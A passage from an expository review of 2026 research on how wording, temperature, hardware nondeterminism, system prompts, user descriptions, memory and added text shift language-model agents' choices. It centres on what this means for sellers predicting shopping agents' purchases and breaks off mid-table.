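Changes in wording are harder to judge, because two phrasings rarely mean exactly the same thing. Researchers began with formatting, which hardly affects meaning. According to *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026), Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that models' results swung widely after superficial changes to a prompt's format. Those models are long out of date, but larger changes in wording still affect newer ones.

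*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports the largest effect. Wang and Zhang asked 82 models to imagine voting in a deadly poll. Anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies if B gets less than half the votes. If B wins, everyone lives. One wording described the outcomes for the individual, starting with the promise that choosing A means survival. The other described what happens to the group if most people choose A and if most choose B. Each model answered each version 20 times at a temperature of 0.1, with no system prompt. The models chose B in 4.3% of the 1,640 trials with the first wording and in 68.8% with the second.

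These percentages include refusals and other unusable answers. Excluding those answers, the figures are 4.5% and 76.5%. The three Mistral models changed most, from never choosing B to always choosing it. The 14 Claude models refused more often, but every usable answer they gave was A with the first wording and B with the second. DeepSeek's models changed least, from choosing B 25% of the time to 35%. The safe option was labelled A both times, so a habit of answering "A" can't explain the difference.

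Even so, the 64.5-point gap probably overstates the effect of wording alone, because the right vote depends on how other people will vote. A voter who wants others to live has more reason to choose B if many of them will choose it too. If all the voters have read the same text, and it emphasizes everyone surviving, more of them are likely to choose B, so some of the shift towards B could be a sensible response to the wording. An agent buying a watch doesn't have to guess how other buyers read the listing. Wang and Zhang's result shows that models can reverse their choices between two descriptions of the same rules, but it is a poor guide to how much rewording a listing would affect a purchase.

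Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, avoid that problem by barely changing the wording. They gave 16 models 14 ethical dilemmas, such as whether a hospital may override a patient's refusal of treatment. The models had to agree or disagree with a statement of the form "They should do it" or with its negation, "They should not do it". Each model answered each version 30 times at a temperature of 0.7. Agreeing with the first statement or disagreeing with the second counted as support for the action. Among four small open models, support rose from 24% to 77% when the statement contained "not".

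The small models agreed with 24% of the proposals and 23% of their opposites, so they mostly disagreed with whatever they read. This is much like always picking the first option. Averaging support for the proposals over the two wordings again gives about 50%, as if the models were indifferent.

Researchers read 198 of the answers and found only one that treated the action as allowed but not required, which would be a coherent reason to reject both statements. They also found that the agree-or-disagree format overcounted genuine support by 38%, and that the reasoning contradicted the final decision in 13% of the answers. The study's largest reported swing, 76 points, comes from longer sentences that also add a goal and a condition, so it doesn't measure the effect of "not" alone.

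Most of the commercial models were steadier. Financial and business dilemmas produced nearly twice as much sensitivity as medical ones, which would matter for trading agents. But each field had only two dilemmas, so the difference may be due to the particular examples chosen.

### Temperature

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. It gives every possible next token i a score z(i), called a logit, and the software then draws a token at random with probability

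p(i) = e^(z(i)/T) / Σ e^(z(j)/T)

where T is the temperature. In a forced choice between A and B, only the difference g = z(A) − z(B) matters, and the formula becomes p(A) = 1/(1 + e^(−g/T)). If g reflects how much more useful the model rates watch A, then the same gap produces very different choices at different temperatures.

| Temperature | Gap of 0.2 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52% | 62% | 82% |
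| 1 | 55% | 73% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 88% | 99.8% |
| 0.1 | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A seller who doesn't know the live agent's temperature can misjudge how often it will buy. But lowering the temperature multiplies every gap by the same factor, including the gap that a price change creates. Halving the temperature doubles both watch A's lead over watch B and the effect of each extra $10, so the lead is still worth the same number of dollars. This also explains why Mazeika and colleagues found correlations above 0.99 between maps made at different temperatures, since correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the numbers.

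Low temperatures can make order effects harder to correct. Suppose watch A's logit is 0.2 higher than watch B's, and being listed first adds 0.5 to either watch's logit. At a temperature of 1, the model picks A 67% of the time when it is first and 43% when it is second. The average is 55%, almost the same as without any position effect. As the temperature approaches zero, those figures approach 100% and 0%, and the average approaches 50%. A tester who lowers the temperature to get cleaner data can therefore miss a real preference, unless they also vary the price.

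All of this assumes that the answer is a single letter. An agent that reasons first samples thousands of tokens, and temperature affects every one. Temperature can therefore change what the agent does on average as well as how much its behavior varies. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested coding agents on 500 software problems, running each of twelve configurations ten times. With one set of tools, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero. Another model, Devstral-2, did about equally well at zero and at its usual setting.

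### Why temperature zero still leaves variation

Identical inputs often produce different outputs even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the token with the highest logit. This happens because computers round numbers, and rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, if a machine that keeps only three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

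The chips that run language models keep more digits but perform enormous numbers of additions, many of them at once. Providers also batch several customers' requests, and the other requests in a batch can change the order of the additions, which shifts the logits slightly. If two tokens are nearly tied, that shift can change which one scores higher, and the model then continues its answer from a different word.

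In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured these shifts on four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They ran the same questions 50 times alongside other requests, on four kinds of chip. About 90% of the token probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. Larger batches caused more variation. The logits shifted by about the same amount everywhere, but this had little effect on probabilities near 0 or 1 and a much larger effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8.

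This follows from the formula for p. At a temperature of 1, with two options, a small change in the logit gap changes the probability by about p(1 − p) times as much. That factor is 0.25 at a probability of 50%, 0.16 at 20% or 80%, and 0.01 at 99%. If rounding shifts the gap by 0.1, a 50% chance becomes 52.5%, while a 99% chance becomes 99.1%. A choice between two similar watches at similar prices falls in the sensitive range. Hardware therefore has the most influence on the choices that a seller most wants to predict, although a shift of two or three percentage points is small compared with the position effects in the mock shop.

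Small differences accumulate over a long task. In the tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, two runs of the same agent usually diverged within the first few percent of their text and then tried different solutions. An agent's score on all 500 problems varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs, and setting the temperature to zero did not reduce this variation. Results on single problems were far less predictable than the total score. DeepSWE-preview, with a different set of tools, solved 34.4% of problems on average, but it solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% in all five. A seller dealing with one customer's agent faces this larger uncertainty about a single task.

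Forced-choice tests don't show how much an agent's use of tools varies between runs. Yagubyan ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks at a temperature of 1. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the details the agents entered into them. The second score fell to 0.52 for vague requests. These differences in detail rarely affected whether an agent completed its task. They could matter more when an agent shops for a watch, because different search terms may bring up different watches.

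### How many queries a measurement takes

If a copy picks watch A with probability p, the share of A in n independent queries has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of the time, the measured share will lie within 1.96 standard errors of p. The 14 out of 20 in the first forced-choice example is therefore 70% give or take 20 points, which does not clearly rule out indifference. When p is near 50%, a margin of 10 points requires 96 queries, a margin of 5 requires 385 and a margin of 1 requires 9,604.

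In the running example, each extra dollar lowers the chance of a sale by about 1.1 percentage points when the odds are close to even. The seller can therefore estimate the agent's indifference price to within about $4 using 385 queries, or about $1 using 9,604. Token probabilities would make most of these queries unnecessary, but none of the models in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* returned usable ones. As a result, the study couldn't separate a preference for a position in the list from a preference for the letter attached to it.

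Repeating the same wordings more times doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of wordings. Suppose a copy's chance of picking A varies between equivalent wordings with a standard deviation of 10 points. A tester who uses four wordings has a margin of error of about 10 points on the average, however often they repeat each one, and needs 16 wordings to reduce it to 5. The live agent will read only one wording, and its chance of picking A could easily be 10 or 20 points from the average.

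### More capable models

Sensitivity to order and wording seems to fall as models improve, particularly when they reason before answering. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, studied 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and found that position affected the final choice mainly at low reasoning effort. More effort also reduced the disadvantage of listings in the middle of the page for every model that had shown one. Among the models that Elkins and Chun tested, the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was 57% less sensitive to framing than the non-reasoning version, while setting the temperature to zero made no difference. A seller can't assume that a live agent will or won't show this improvement, because the agent's operator sets the reasoning effort, and more effort costs more money.

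Variation from rounding errors has not followed the same trend. Fu and colleagues found about as much of it in a model with 12 billion parameters as in one with 270 million. The commercial models in the poll experiment also seem to be affected by wording, but Wang and Zhang grouped their results by developer, so they can't show whether the newer models in each group did better.

Some order effects may remain however capable models become, because a choice between two equally good watches has no correct answer. A better model will detect smaller differences between the watches, but when no difference matters to its principal, something else has to determine the choice. If list order determines it, the seller of the watch listed second loses a sale because of its position, even though the principal is no worse off.

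## Task setting, system prompts and added text

A live shopping agent receives a lot of text that a bare test question omits, such as its operator's rules, a description of its user, news, and notes on past purchases. Unlike list order, these additions can change what the agent ought to do, so a different answer is not necessarily a mistake. They can also change the answer much more than a paraphrase or a different temperature does.

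### The same choice in five writing tasks

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (June 2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues gave five models the same forced choices within four writing tasks: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blog script. They named the task in a line before the question and, in a line after it, told the model to reason within that task before picking A or B. In a fifth setting, which they called neutral, the model saw only the question. They showed every pair of options in both orders and collected more than 1.2 million choices.

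In half of the study, the models chose between 15 countries on four matters of taste, such as which has "better vibes", and on two more factual ones, democracy and life expectancy. For each model and trait, Trhlik and colleagues compared every pair of the five settings and tested whether the choices differed by more than chance. The difference was significant in 37% of the 300 comparisons, and in the same share (22 of 60) for Llama 3.3 70B, the most sensitive of the open models. Paraphrasing the question changed that model's choices significantly in 10% of comparisons (3 of 30), and changing the temperature did so in 5% (8 of 150).

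A test at the usual 5% threshold comes out positive about 5% of the time even when nothing has changed, so the temperature result matches what chance alone would produce. The paraphrase result could easily be chance too, since three or more of 30 independent tests would come out positive by chance about one time in five. The effect of the task is far too large to be chance. But these percentages measure how many shifts were detectable, not how big they were.

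The other half of the study measures how much the setting changes a model's preferences. It repeated the method of Mazeika and colleagues with 50 outcomes, including deaths averted, sums of money, animals saved and nuclear war, and fitted a separate preference map for each model in each setting. The rankings from different settings had an average correlation of 0.96, yet 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of settings. As with the kayaks and asteroids in the original study, the correlation stays high because outcomes that are far apart keep their order while neighbors swap places. The 60.8% also counts an outcome if it changed rank between any of ten pairs of settings. For any single pair, 21.9% of outcomes moved significantly, and the average move was 2.5 places.

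Exchange rates between outcomes were less stable. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" at zero and divided one outcome's utility by another's. If a life saved has a utility of 3 and a gain of $1 million has a utility of 1.5, the life is worth two such gains. They calculated this ratio in all five settings and divided the largest result by the smallest. The median factor, averaged over the five models, was 2.47. The typical factor between two randomly chosen settings was about 1.55. For human lives against $1 million or $100 million, the largest ratio was 1.89 times the smallest.

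These factors somewhat overstate the effect of the task. Five measurements of the same ratio would differ a little through sampling noise alone, and a ratio can become very large when the utility in the denominator is close to zero. If that utility falls from 0.1 to 0.02, the ratio grows fivefold, although the outcome's utility has barely changed. Near-zero denominators probably account for much of the most extreme tenth of pairs, which shifted by a factor of about 22 or more.

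A seller needs exchange rates more than rankings, because a price is an exchange rate. If waterproofing were worth $20 to an agent in one setting, a factor of 2.47 would make it worth about $49 in another. However, none of the five tasks was a purchase, and a watch with listed specifications gives a model more information than a vague subject like the general feel of Peru. In the study, rankings moved most for animals and human lives and least for world events. Sums of money mostly kept their order, except that Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated debts differently when writing for Reddit.

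### The neutral prompt

A bare question produces a particular and atypical style of judgment, so the answers shouldn't be treated as a measurement of what the model prefers when nothing interferes. In the neutral setting, where the models saw only the question, their reasoning read like a formal essay and hedged more than in any other setting. Compared with its own average across the five settings, every model leaned towards the richer countries of the Global North in the neutral setting and towards the Global South when writing a video blog. In the maps of 50 outcomes, the neutral setting differed from the others more than any setting except Reddit did.

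Trhlik and colleagues suggest that each task draws on different material from the model's training, which included both Reddit and newspapers. The model may instead be adjusting its output to what readers of each format expect. Their experiment can't separate these explanations. The difference doesn't matter to a seller who only wants to predict a choice, but it does matter for deciding whether the agent has made an error. Someone who asks for a video script may well want examples that suit the audience, so the task is relevant context. But a person buying a watch has no audience, and if the agent chose differently because the request happened to resemble a Reddit post, that would be a frame effect.

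This part of the problem is fairly easy to remedy. The seller knows that the live agent will be shopping, so the seller can test the offline copy in a mock shop, as Allouah and colleagues did, instead of asking it questions with no shopping context.

### Are more capable models more sensitive?

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five models, appears to be the most sensitive to its task, and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, appears to be the least sensitive. Comparing different measures makes this pattern less clear.

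| Model | Country comparisons that changed | Average shift in an outcome's rank | Median factor in exchange rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 2.7 places | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37% | 1.5 places | 2.15 |
| Qwen3 30B | 35% | 3.0 places | 2.33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 33% | 2.9 places | 2.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 2.6 places | 3.68 |

Claude's rankings moved slightly less than those of Llama 3.1 8B, but 33% of Claude's rank shifts were statistically significant, compared with 12% of Llama's. This difference partly reflects Claude's consistency within each setting, because even a small shift is easy to detect when a model gives nearly the same answer every time, while noise can hide a larger one. Consistency is less likely to explain the changes in exchange rates. Noise should inflate those changes most for the noisiest models, yet Claude's exchange rates moved the most.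 Five models from four developers are too few to show whether capability or something else about their training is responsible.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested a larger sample of 22 models on moral dilemmas, then added a detail about the consequences, the victims' suffering or the victims' relationship to the person deciding. Most models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break a moral rule. Sensitivity rose in newer open models, such as those from Meta and DeepSeek, but fell in newer proprietary ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. They also surveyed 132 people, whose answers moved by 8 to 12 points, so the models were not unusually sensitive. Some of the added details may also be good reasons to change an answer, since smuggling medicine for one's own child is arguably different from smuggling it for a stranger. A better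 model should probably respond more to facts like that and not at all to list order, which would raise its sensitivity on tests like this one and lower it on tests of list order.

### Instructions to a negotiator

A system prompt can tell an agent how hard to bargain. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tried to separate the effect of such instructions from those of the model's tier and provider. They ran 9,840 negotiations between AI agents using nine models. These were a flagship, a middle and a baseline model from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment. The seller's cost was 30 per unit and the retail price was 60, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low.

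The prompt also gave each agent a patience figure δ, and both agents knew both values. A profit π agreed in round t counted as δ^(t−1) × π. A $100 profit agreed in the third round is therefore worth $81 with δ = 0.9 but $16 with δ = 0.4, so an agent with the lower δ has good reason to settle early.

A patient buyer facing an impatient seller (0.9 against 0.4) received 71% of the joint profit. With the figures reversed, the buyer received 40%. This effect is intended, since a principal who can't wait should accept worse terms. But according to game theory, the buyer's share should have fallen from about 91% to 13%, so the shift was in the right direction but only about 40% as large as it should have been. The agents pulled every split towards half and half, although nobody had asked them to.

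Liang and Xu call patience the strongest single influence on the split and attribute 90% of the explained variation to it. Their breakdown compares patience with the model's tier, the buyer's demand and who made the first offer, but leaves out the provider. The four factors together explain only 15% of the total variation. When two copies of the same model bargained, the buyer's average share was 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. The patience figures produced a gap about as wide. The model's tier affected the two sides' total profit much more than how they divided it.

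Results also depended on the opponent. Buyers running on Qwen3-Max took 91% of the profit from sellers running on the same model, but 61% from sellers running on Gemini 3 Pro. A counterparty who tested Qwen by having it bargain against itself would expect a much tougher buyer than the fairly ordinary one they would meet. Removing messages, so that the agents exchanged only numbers, had smaller and less consistent effects. GPT-5-mini's share as a buyer rose from 42% to 51%, Google's two stronger models shifted in favor of sellers, and five of the nine models showed no detectable change.

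Understating the principal's patience in the prompt sometimes improved the agent's results. When the principal's true patience was 0.9, stating 0.9 worked best on average for all nine models as sellers, but five of the nine did better as buyers with a lower figure. GPT-4o-mini earned 278 more per negotiation with a figure of 0.7. Liang and Xu picked the best of three figures after seeing the results, which slightly inflates the gains. Since the opponent also saw the figure, it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the agent's own behavior. Real negotiators usually hide their deadlines, but the study didn't test a hidden figure.

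The prompts also forbade agents to accept a contract that would lose them money. The flagship models always complied when they bargained with copies of themselves. When flagships from different providers bargained with each other, 3 of 1,440 negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for one side, each time with Qwen3-Max as the seller. Among the baseline models, 19% of negotiations ended in such a contract, and almost all of these involved the two models that don't reason before answering. Instructions in a system prompt therefore predict a strong model's behavior well but a weak model's rather poorly.

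### Emotional tone

A company might ask for a friendly or stern agent without meaning to change what it buys. In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) assigned buyer and seller agents one of five emotions or none and had them haggle over 350 real products. Buyers with no assigned emotion reached a deal in 15.3% of negotiations, compared with 28.9% for happy buyers and 0.4% for angry ones.

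All of these rates look low because half of the negotiations could not properly end in a deal, since the buyer's budget was only 80% of what the product had cost the seller. Happy buyers therefore probably closed more than half of the possible deals, while angry buyers lost nearly all of them.

Each emotion came with a line of advice. The advice for anger was to "resist aggressive discount requests", which suits a seller and could have confused the angry buyers. But when Luca and colleagues removed the advice and left only the one-word name of the emotion in the system prompt, the deal rates were again about 15%, 29% and 0.4%, so the advice doesn't explain the angry buyers' results.

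The effect on prices is less clear. Fearful buyers obtained an average discount of 17%, compared with 10% for happy buyers and 9% for those with no emotion. But these averages include only completed deals, and fearful buyers completed just 3.5% of their negotiations. They may have closed only the few deals where a large discount was easy to get. The five models are also old. The newest are Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1.

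Someone who asks for an angry tone presumably still wants the product, so the lost deals are a side effect, unless the principal wanted an agent that walks away. A tone setting is a problem for an exploiter with an offline copy, because it can change whether any trade happens and the exploiter sees it only once the conversation has begun.

### Who the agent thinks it is buying for

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, measured what a description of the user does to an agent's valuations. They gave three models 240 choices between two hotel rooms in Hong Kong. The rooms differed in view, floor, access to the hotel's club, minibar, smartphone, cancellation terms and price, which ranged from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night. They fitted a logit model, as Allouah and colleagues did for the mock shop, with a coefficient β for each feature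 and for the price. The value of a feature in money is then

value of feature k = β(k) / |β(price)|

If club access adds 2 to the score and every HK$100 in price subtracts 0.2, club access is worth HK$1,000. They estimated these values with no information about the user, then for a business traveler who wants the most comfortable stay possible and whose company pays for everything, and then for a student traveling as cheaply as possible.

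| Value of club access | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | HK$1,874 | HK$1,349 | HK$849 |
| Business traveler | HK$9,746 | HK$12,730 | HK$92,562 |
| Student | −HK$190 | HK$160 | Always chose the cheaper room |

No two rooms in the test differed in price by more than HK$1,600, so any larger value, including Llama's first figure, is an extrapolation. The figure of HK$92,562 is therefore not evidence that a hotel could charge that much. The business description made the models almost indifferent to price, so the price coefficient in the denominator shrank towards zero and the ratio became very large. The student description had the opposite effect, and price decided more than 95% of Llama's and GPT-4o's choices. That left hardly any information about the other features, so Llama's negative value shouldn't be taken as a dislike of clubs.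 *A Cue's Hidden Price* calls its estimates "prompt-conditional" price equivalents, which describes these figures better than "willingness to pay" does.

Most of this shift is what the user asked for. An agent told that the company pays for everything and wants maximum comfort has little reason to save money, and one told to be as budget-friendly as possible should pick the cheap room. But the models' valuations shifted far more than those of real guests. In the guest survey that Reusens and colleagues used for comparison, business travelers valued club access at HK$513 and leisure travelers at HK$411, a difference of 25%. The business description multiplied the models' valuations by between 5 and 109. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the surveyed guests had not all been promised that someone else would pay. Still, few real students would refuse a much better room to save a trivial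 sum, and Gemini never paid extra.

When Reusens and colleagues showed Gemini three earlier choices in which the business traveler had taken the more expensive room, its price coefficient changed sign. Gemini then tended to choose the more expensive room even after the fitted model had accounted for every other listed feature. This is clearly a side effect, because the user had asked for comfort, and a higher price doesn't itself make a room more comfortable.

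By comparison, swapping the two rooms in each question changed the value of club access by 9% to 18%. A hotel that tested GPT-4o without a user description might price club access at HK$1,300. It would then lose nearly every student's agent and charge business travelers' agents far less than they would have paid. The hotel would have to test descriptions of several kinds of customer to find the problem, because testing more paraphrases would not reveal it. It would then need a way to tell which kind of customer had sent each agent.

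### Memory

Agents increasingly carry notes from one session to the next, and these notes can determine what they buy. In one example from *HabitusMem* (2026), a dog owner asks an agent to buy dog food without naming a brand, size or address. The agent's memory holds the owner's remark that the dog loves one expensive brand. In all four trials, the agent bought that brand and had it delivered to the right address, as the memory is intended to make possible. A rival brand that had measured the same model's preferences without the note would have predicted the wrong purchase.

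The agent's inferences also depend on how the system stores the past. *Beyond Sequences* (2026) describes a shopper looking at storage racks. Given the shopper's ordinary history, a model recommended a two-tier rack at 44.76, citing the low prices paid for a shoe cabinet and a floor mat. Given a record of which options the shopper had picked over others, it recommended the five-tier version at 89.76, citing a taste for larger furniture. Both arguments are reasonable, but the second rack is about twice the price of the first. This single example shows that the form of the record can matter, but not how often it does.

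The hotel experiment offers more systematic evidence, since a list of past choices is a simple kind of memory. When shown three earlier choices of the more expensive room, with no description of the user, Llama valued club access 6.4 times as much as it did without them, GPT-4o 8.5 times and Gemini 10.1 times. These choices suggest a user who will pay for quality, but the rooms differed in several ways, so three choices are weak evidence for a tenfold change. The models' valuations also sometimes moved in the wrong direction. For instance, after one clear example of the user choosing the cheaper room, GPT-4o placed a higher value on every feature except the minibar.

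Notes can also affect unrelated decisions. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) examines cases where a personal trait recorded in memory, such as being careful with money, pushes an agent towards worse settings in an unrelated task. It compares agents with no memories, neutral memories and memories that express the trait. It counts a shift as drift only if the trait memories move the settings significantly further in the bad direction than the neutral memories do. The neutral memories serve as a control because any extra text, whatever its content, might change the answer slightly.

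### Added text that should change nothing

In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), attaching unrelated sentences to the items lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by 8%. Text that builds up over a long session can also change a model's stated beliefs. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports a 54.7% shift for GPT-5 after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety, and a 27.2% shift for Grok 4 after it read political texts from the opposing side. Neither belief experiment involved buying anything. A tester also needs to know the right answer before calling such a shift an error, since a good argument can justify a change of mind.

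Dutch books offer a way around that difficulty. A headline may be a perfectly good reason to change a forecast, but it can't be a reason to give probabilities that contradict one another. Andrews and Sarkar used this in *Dutch Books for Language Models* (September 2026). They showed models a stock's returns over the previous 60 days and asked, in separate sessions, for the probabilities of 14 events. The events came from dividing the next day's return into four ranges and taking every combination of them. They then calculated the largest profit that an exploiter could guarantee by betting at the stated odds:

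profit = max over b of [ min over j of Σ b(i) × (M(i,j) − p(i)) ], where Σ |b(i)| ≤ 1

Here p(i) is the model's probability for event i, and b(i) is the amount staked on it, which is negative for a bet against it. M(i,j) is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. The sum is the exploiter's gain in outcome j. The minimum gives the gain in the exploiter's worst outcome, the maximum gives the highest such gain over all sets of bets, and the last condition limits the total stake to $1. The profit is zero exactly when the probabilities are consistent with one another.

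In the earlier example, a model put a moderate fall at 40.00%, a moderate rise at 38.33% and one or the other at 81.67%. With $1 to stake, the exploiter bets a third of a dollar on each of the first two events and a third against the combined one. If the stock falls moderately, the gain is (0.6000 − 0.3833 − 0.1833)/3, or 1.11 cents. If it moves sharply in either direction, the gain is (−0.4000 − 0.3833 + 0.8167)/3, also 1.11 cents. Andrews and Sarkar show that this number is also the smallest amount by which the probabilities would have to move to become consistent. Raising the first two by 1.11 points and lowering the third by 1.11 gives 41.11%, 39.44% and 80.56%, so the first two sum to the third, apart from rounding.

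Of the 15 models, GPT-OSS-120B was the least exploitable, at 0.21 cents per dollar staked. Mistral Small 3.2 was the most exploitable, at nearly a hundred times that amount. The models differed far less in accuracy, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216, although the more consistent models tended to be more accurate. Two models can therefore forecast about equally well even when one is much more exploitable than the other.

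Andrews and Sarkar then changed one thing at a time in the queries to GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent of the 15.

| Change to the query | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|
| Adding a count of past returns in each range | Lower |
| Adding a forecasting procedure to follow | Much higher |
| Naming the company | Somewhat higher |
| Naming the company and adding a news headline | Much higher |
| Adding an irrelevant remark | Higher for most remarks, by up to about ten times |
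| Asking about an event and its opposite together | Lower |
| Asking about two loosely related events together | Higher |
| Asking about all 14 events together | Almost zero |
| Averaging up to five answers | Slightly lower |

Adding a headline with real news about the company made the model easier to exploit, even though the information was useful. The headline should change the forecast, but the test doesn't require anyone to decide by how much. The same headline accompanied all 14 questions, so the answers should still have been consistent with each other. The forecasting procedure, which told the model to count the past returns in each range, start from those proportions and then apply its judgment, also made the model easier to exploit. Giving the model the finished counts helped. One possible reason is that the procedure left each session to do its own counting and adjusting, which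 made the separate answers less consistent.

The irrelevant remarks came from the person asking. In one of the two most harmful, the person admitted knowing little about forecasting and gave a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. The other was "I'm feeling really optimistic about this". Mentioning a morning coffee or a phone battery at 70% also significantly raised the profit an exploiter could make by betting against the model's inconsistent answers. A pull towards the number 70 can't be the whole explanation, because the coffee remark contains no number, but it would be enough to create a profit. Suppose a model would put an event at 30% and its opposite at 70%, and the remark draws each answer a tenth of the way towards 70%. The answers become 34% and 70%, which add up to 104%, and an exploiter who bets against both earns 2 cents per dollar staked whatever happens, roughly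 ten times the model's ordinary figure.

Sampling noise explains very little of the inconsistency. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions of 95% of the questions, so averaging hardly helped. Someone trying to exploit the model could expect contradictions found on an offline copy to recur when the query is identical, but a single added remark might change them.

The exploiter also chooses which questions to ask, and asking about more events can raise the guaranteed profit but never lowers it. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about two stocks together, questions about combinations, such as both falling sharply, added 0.24 cents per dollar. Questions about a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead gave profits of 0.7 to 0.8 cents. These variations, like those in the table, involved one model and one kind of forecast, and other models may respond differently.

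When asked for all 14 probabilities in one query, the model gave answers about as inconsistent as rounding alone would make them. It can evidently produce consistent odds when it sees the events together, but fails to when asked about each one separately. This exploiter would therefore gain almost nothing from an agent that posts a complete table of prices, while the same model could lose money on every set of related bets if it answered one customer at a time.

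## Whether measured preferences predict behaviour in other settings

The experiments with writing tasks and added text changed what the model read, but in many of them the model still answered the same kind of question. A live purchase also changes the task, because the agent searches, reads reviews, compares eight watches instead of the two in the test, and spends someone's money. The seller therefore needs to know how well a preference map made in one setting predicts choices in another, which is called transfer. The simplest measure of transfer is accuracy, the share of choices in the new setting that the map predicts correctly.

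| Test of the map | What the seller tries to predict | What differs from the original questions |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out choices | Pairs of watches left out of the fitting | Only the pair |
| Larger menus | The pick from a page of eight watches | The number of options |
| Another kind of task | Advice, bargaining or a piece of work | What the model has to do |
| Live trade | A purchase by a customer's agent | Potentially everything, including the system prompt, the customer and the stakes |

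A preference map can pass the tests at the top of this table and fail those further down, because each change gives the model new reasons to choose differently.

### Held-out choices

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026) had seven models choose between outcomes such as saving people of one nationality or another, saving different animals, and enacting different policies. Preference maps fitted to these choices correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices withheld from fitting, and the least accurate of the 28 maps predicted 88.9%.

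Such a high figure is possible because most randomly drawn pairs are easy. Suppose the utilities on a map follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and single choices vary as they did in the example with three watches. Even a perfect map can't predict that random variation, so its accuracy on random pairs is

accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(s)/π

With s = 5.6, this comes to 94.4%. But only about 7% of the pairs would be at least as close as watches A and B, where the copy's choices split 70% to 30%. On those pairs, the perfect map would be right about 60% of the time. The overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on the close pairs that a seller has to price.

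### Adding an option to the menu

The seller needs an extra assumption to forecast sales from a page of eight watches using results from pairs. The assumption, which economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that the ratio of one watch's sales to another's stays the same whatever else is on the page. Suppose watch A wins 70% of its comparisons with each of seven rivals. Under this assumption, three of each rival sell for every seven of A. The rivals' sales add up to 21, so A gets 7 of every 28 sales, or 25%. If the assumption fails, the seller's forecast for the page will be wrong even when every forecast for a pair is right.

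Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested the assumption on twelve models. They asked each model to choose between two investment portfolios, each with a stated expected return and risk, by answering with one letter. Then they added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than either. Nobody who wants more return and less risk would pick it, so it should not affect the choice between the original two.

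Buchanan and Foster scored each model with the index 2/(1 + e^|D|), where D is the change in the log odds between the original portfolios. A score of 1 means the odds stayed the same, and lower scores mean they changed more. Average scores ranged from 0.122 to 0.920.

| Model | Index | Odds change by a factor of about | Equivalent change in expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.122 | 15 | 1.8 percentage points |
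| GPT-4o | 0.301 | 5.6 | 4.5 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.802 | 1.5 | 0.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.920 | 1.2 | 4.1 points |

The last two columns are rough conversions from the average scores. The final one divides D by the amount that an extra percentage point of return adds to the model's log odds, which Buchanan and Foster also estimated, at 1.482 for Gemma and 0.039 for Llama. Llama's odds look stable because they barely respond to anything, including large differences in return. The useless third option moved Llama more than twice as far as Gemma when the shift is measured in return, which a seller would convert into a price.

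Such a shift is more likely to change the final choice when the model was close to indifferent between the options. Changing the odds by a factor of 15 moves a 50% chance to 94% or 6%, but it lowers a 99.9% chance only to about 98.5%. Buchanan and Foster therefore conclude that the order of a model's preferences stays fairly stable while their strength does not. All twelve models favored a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk whenever one was available, and preference cycles were rare. The experiment covered only investments and answers given without reasoning, so an agent that thinks before choosing a watch may handle a poor third option better.

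### Advice, refusals and effort

Preferences measured in one activity may also have to predict behaviour in another. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured five unnamed leading models' preferences among 72 potential donation recipients. In separate sessions, they gave the models other tasks involving the same entities, without ever telling them to act on their preferences.

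| What the model did | Correlation with its measured preferences |
|---|---|
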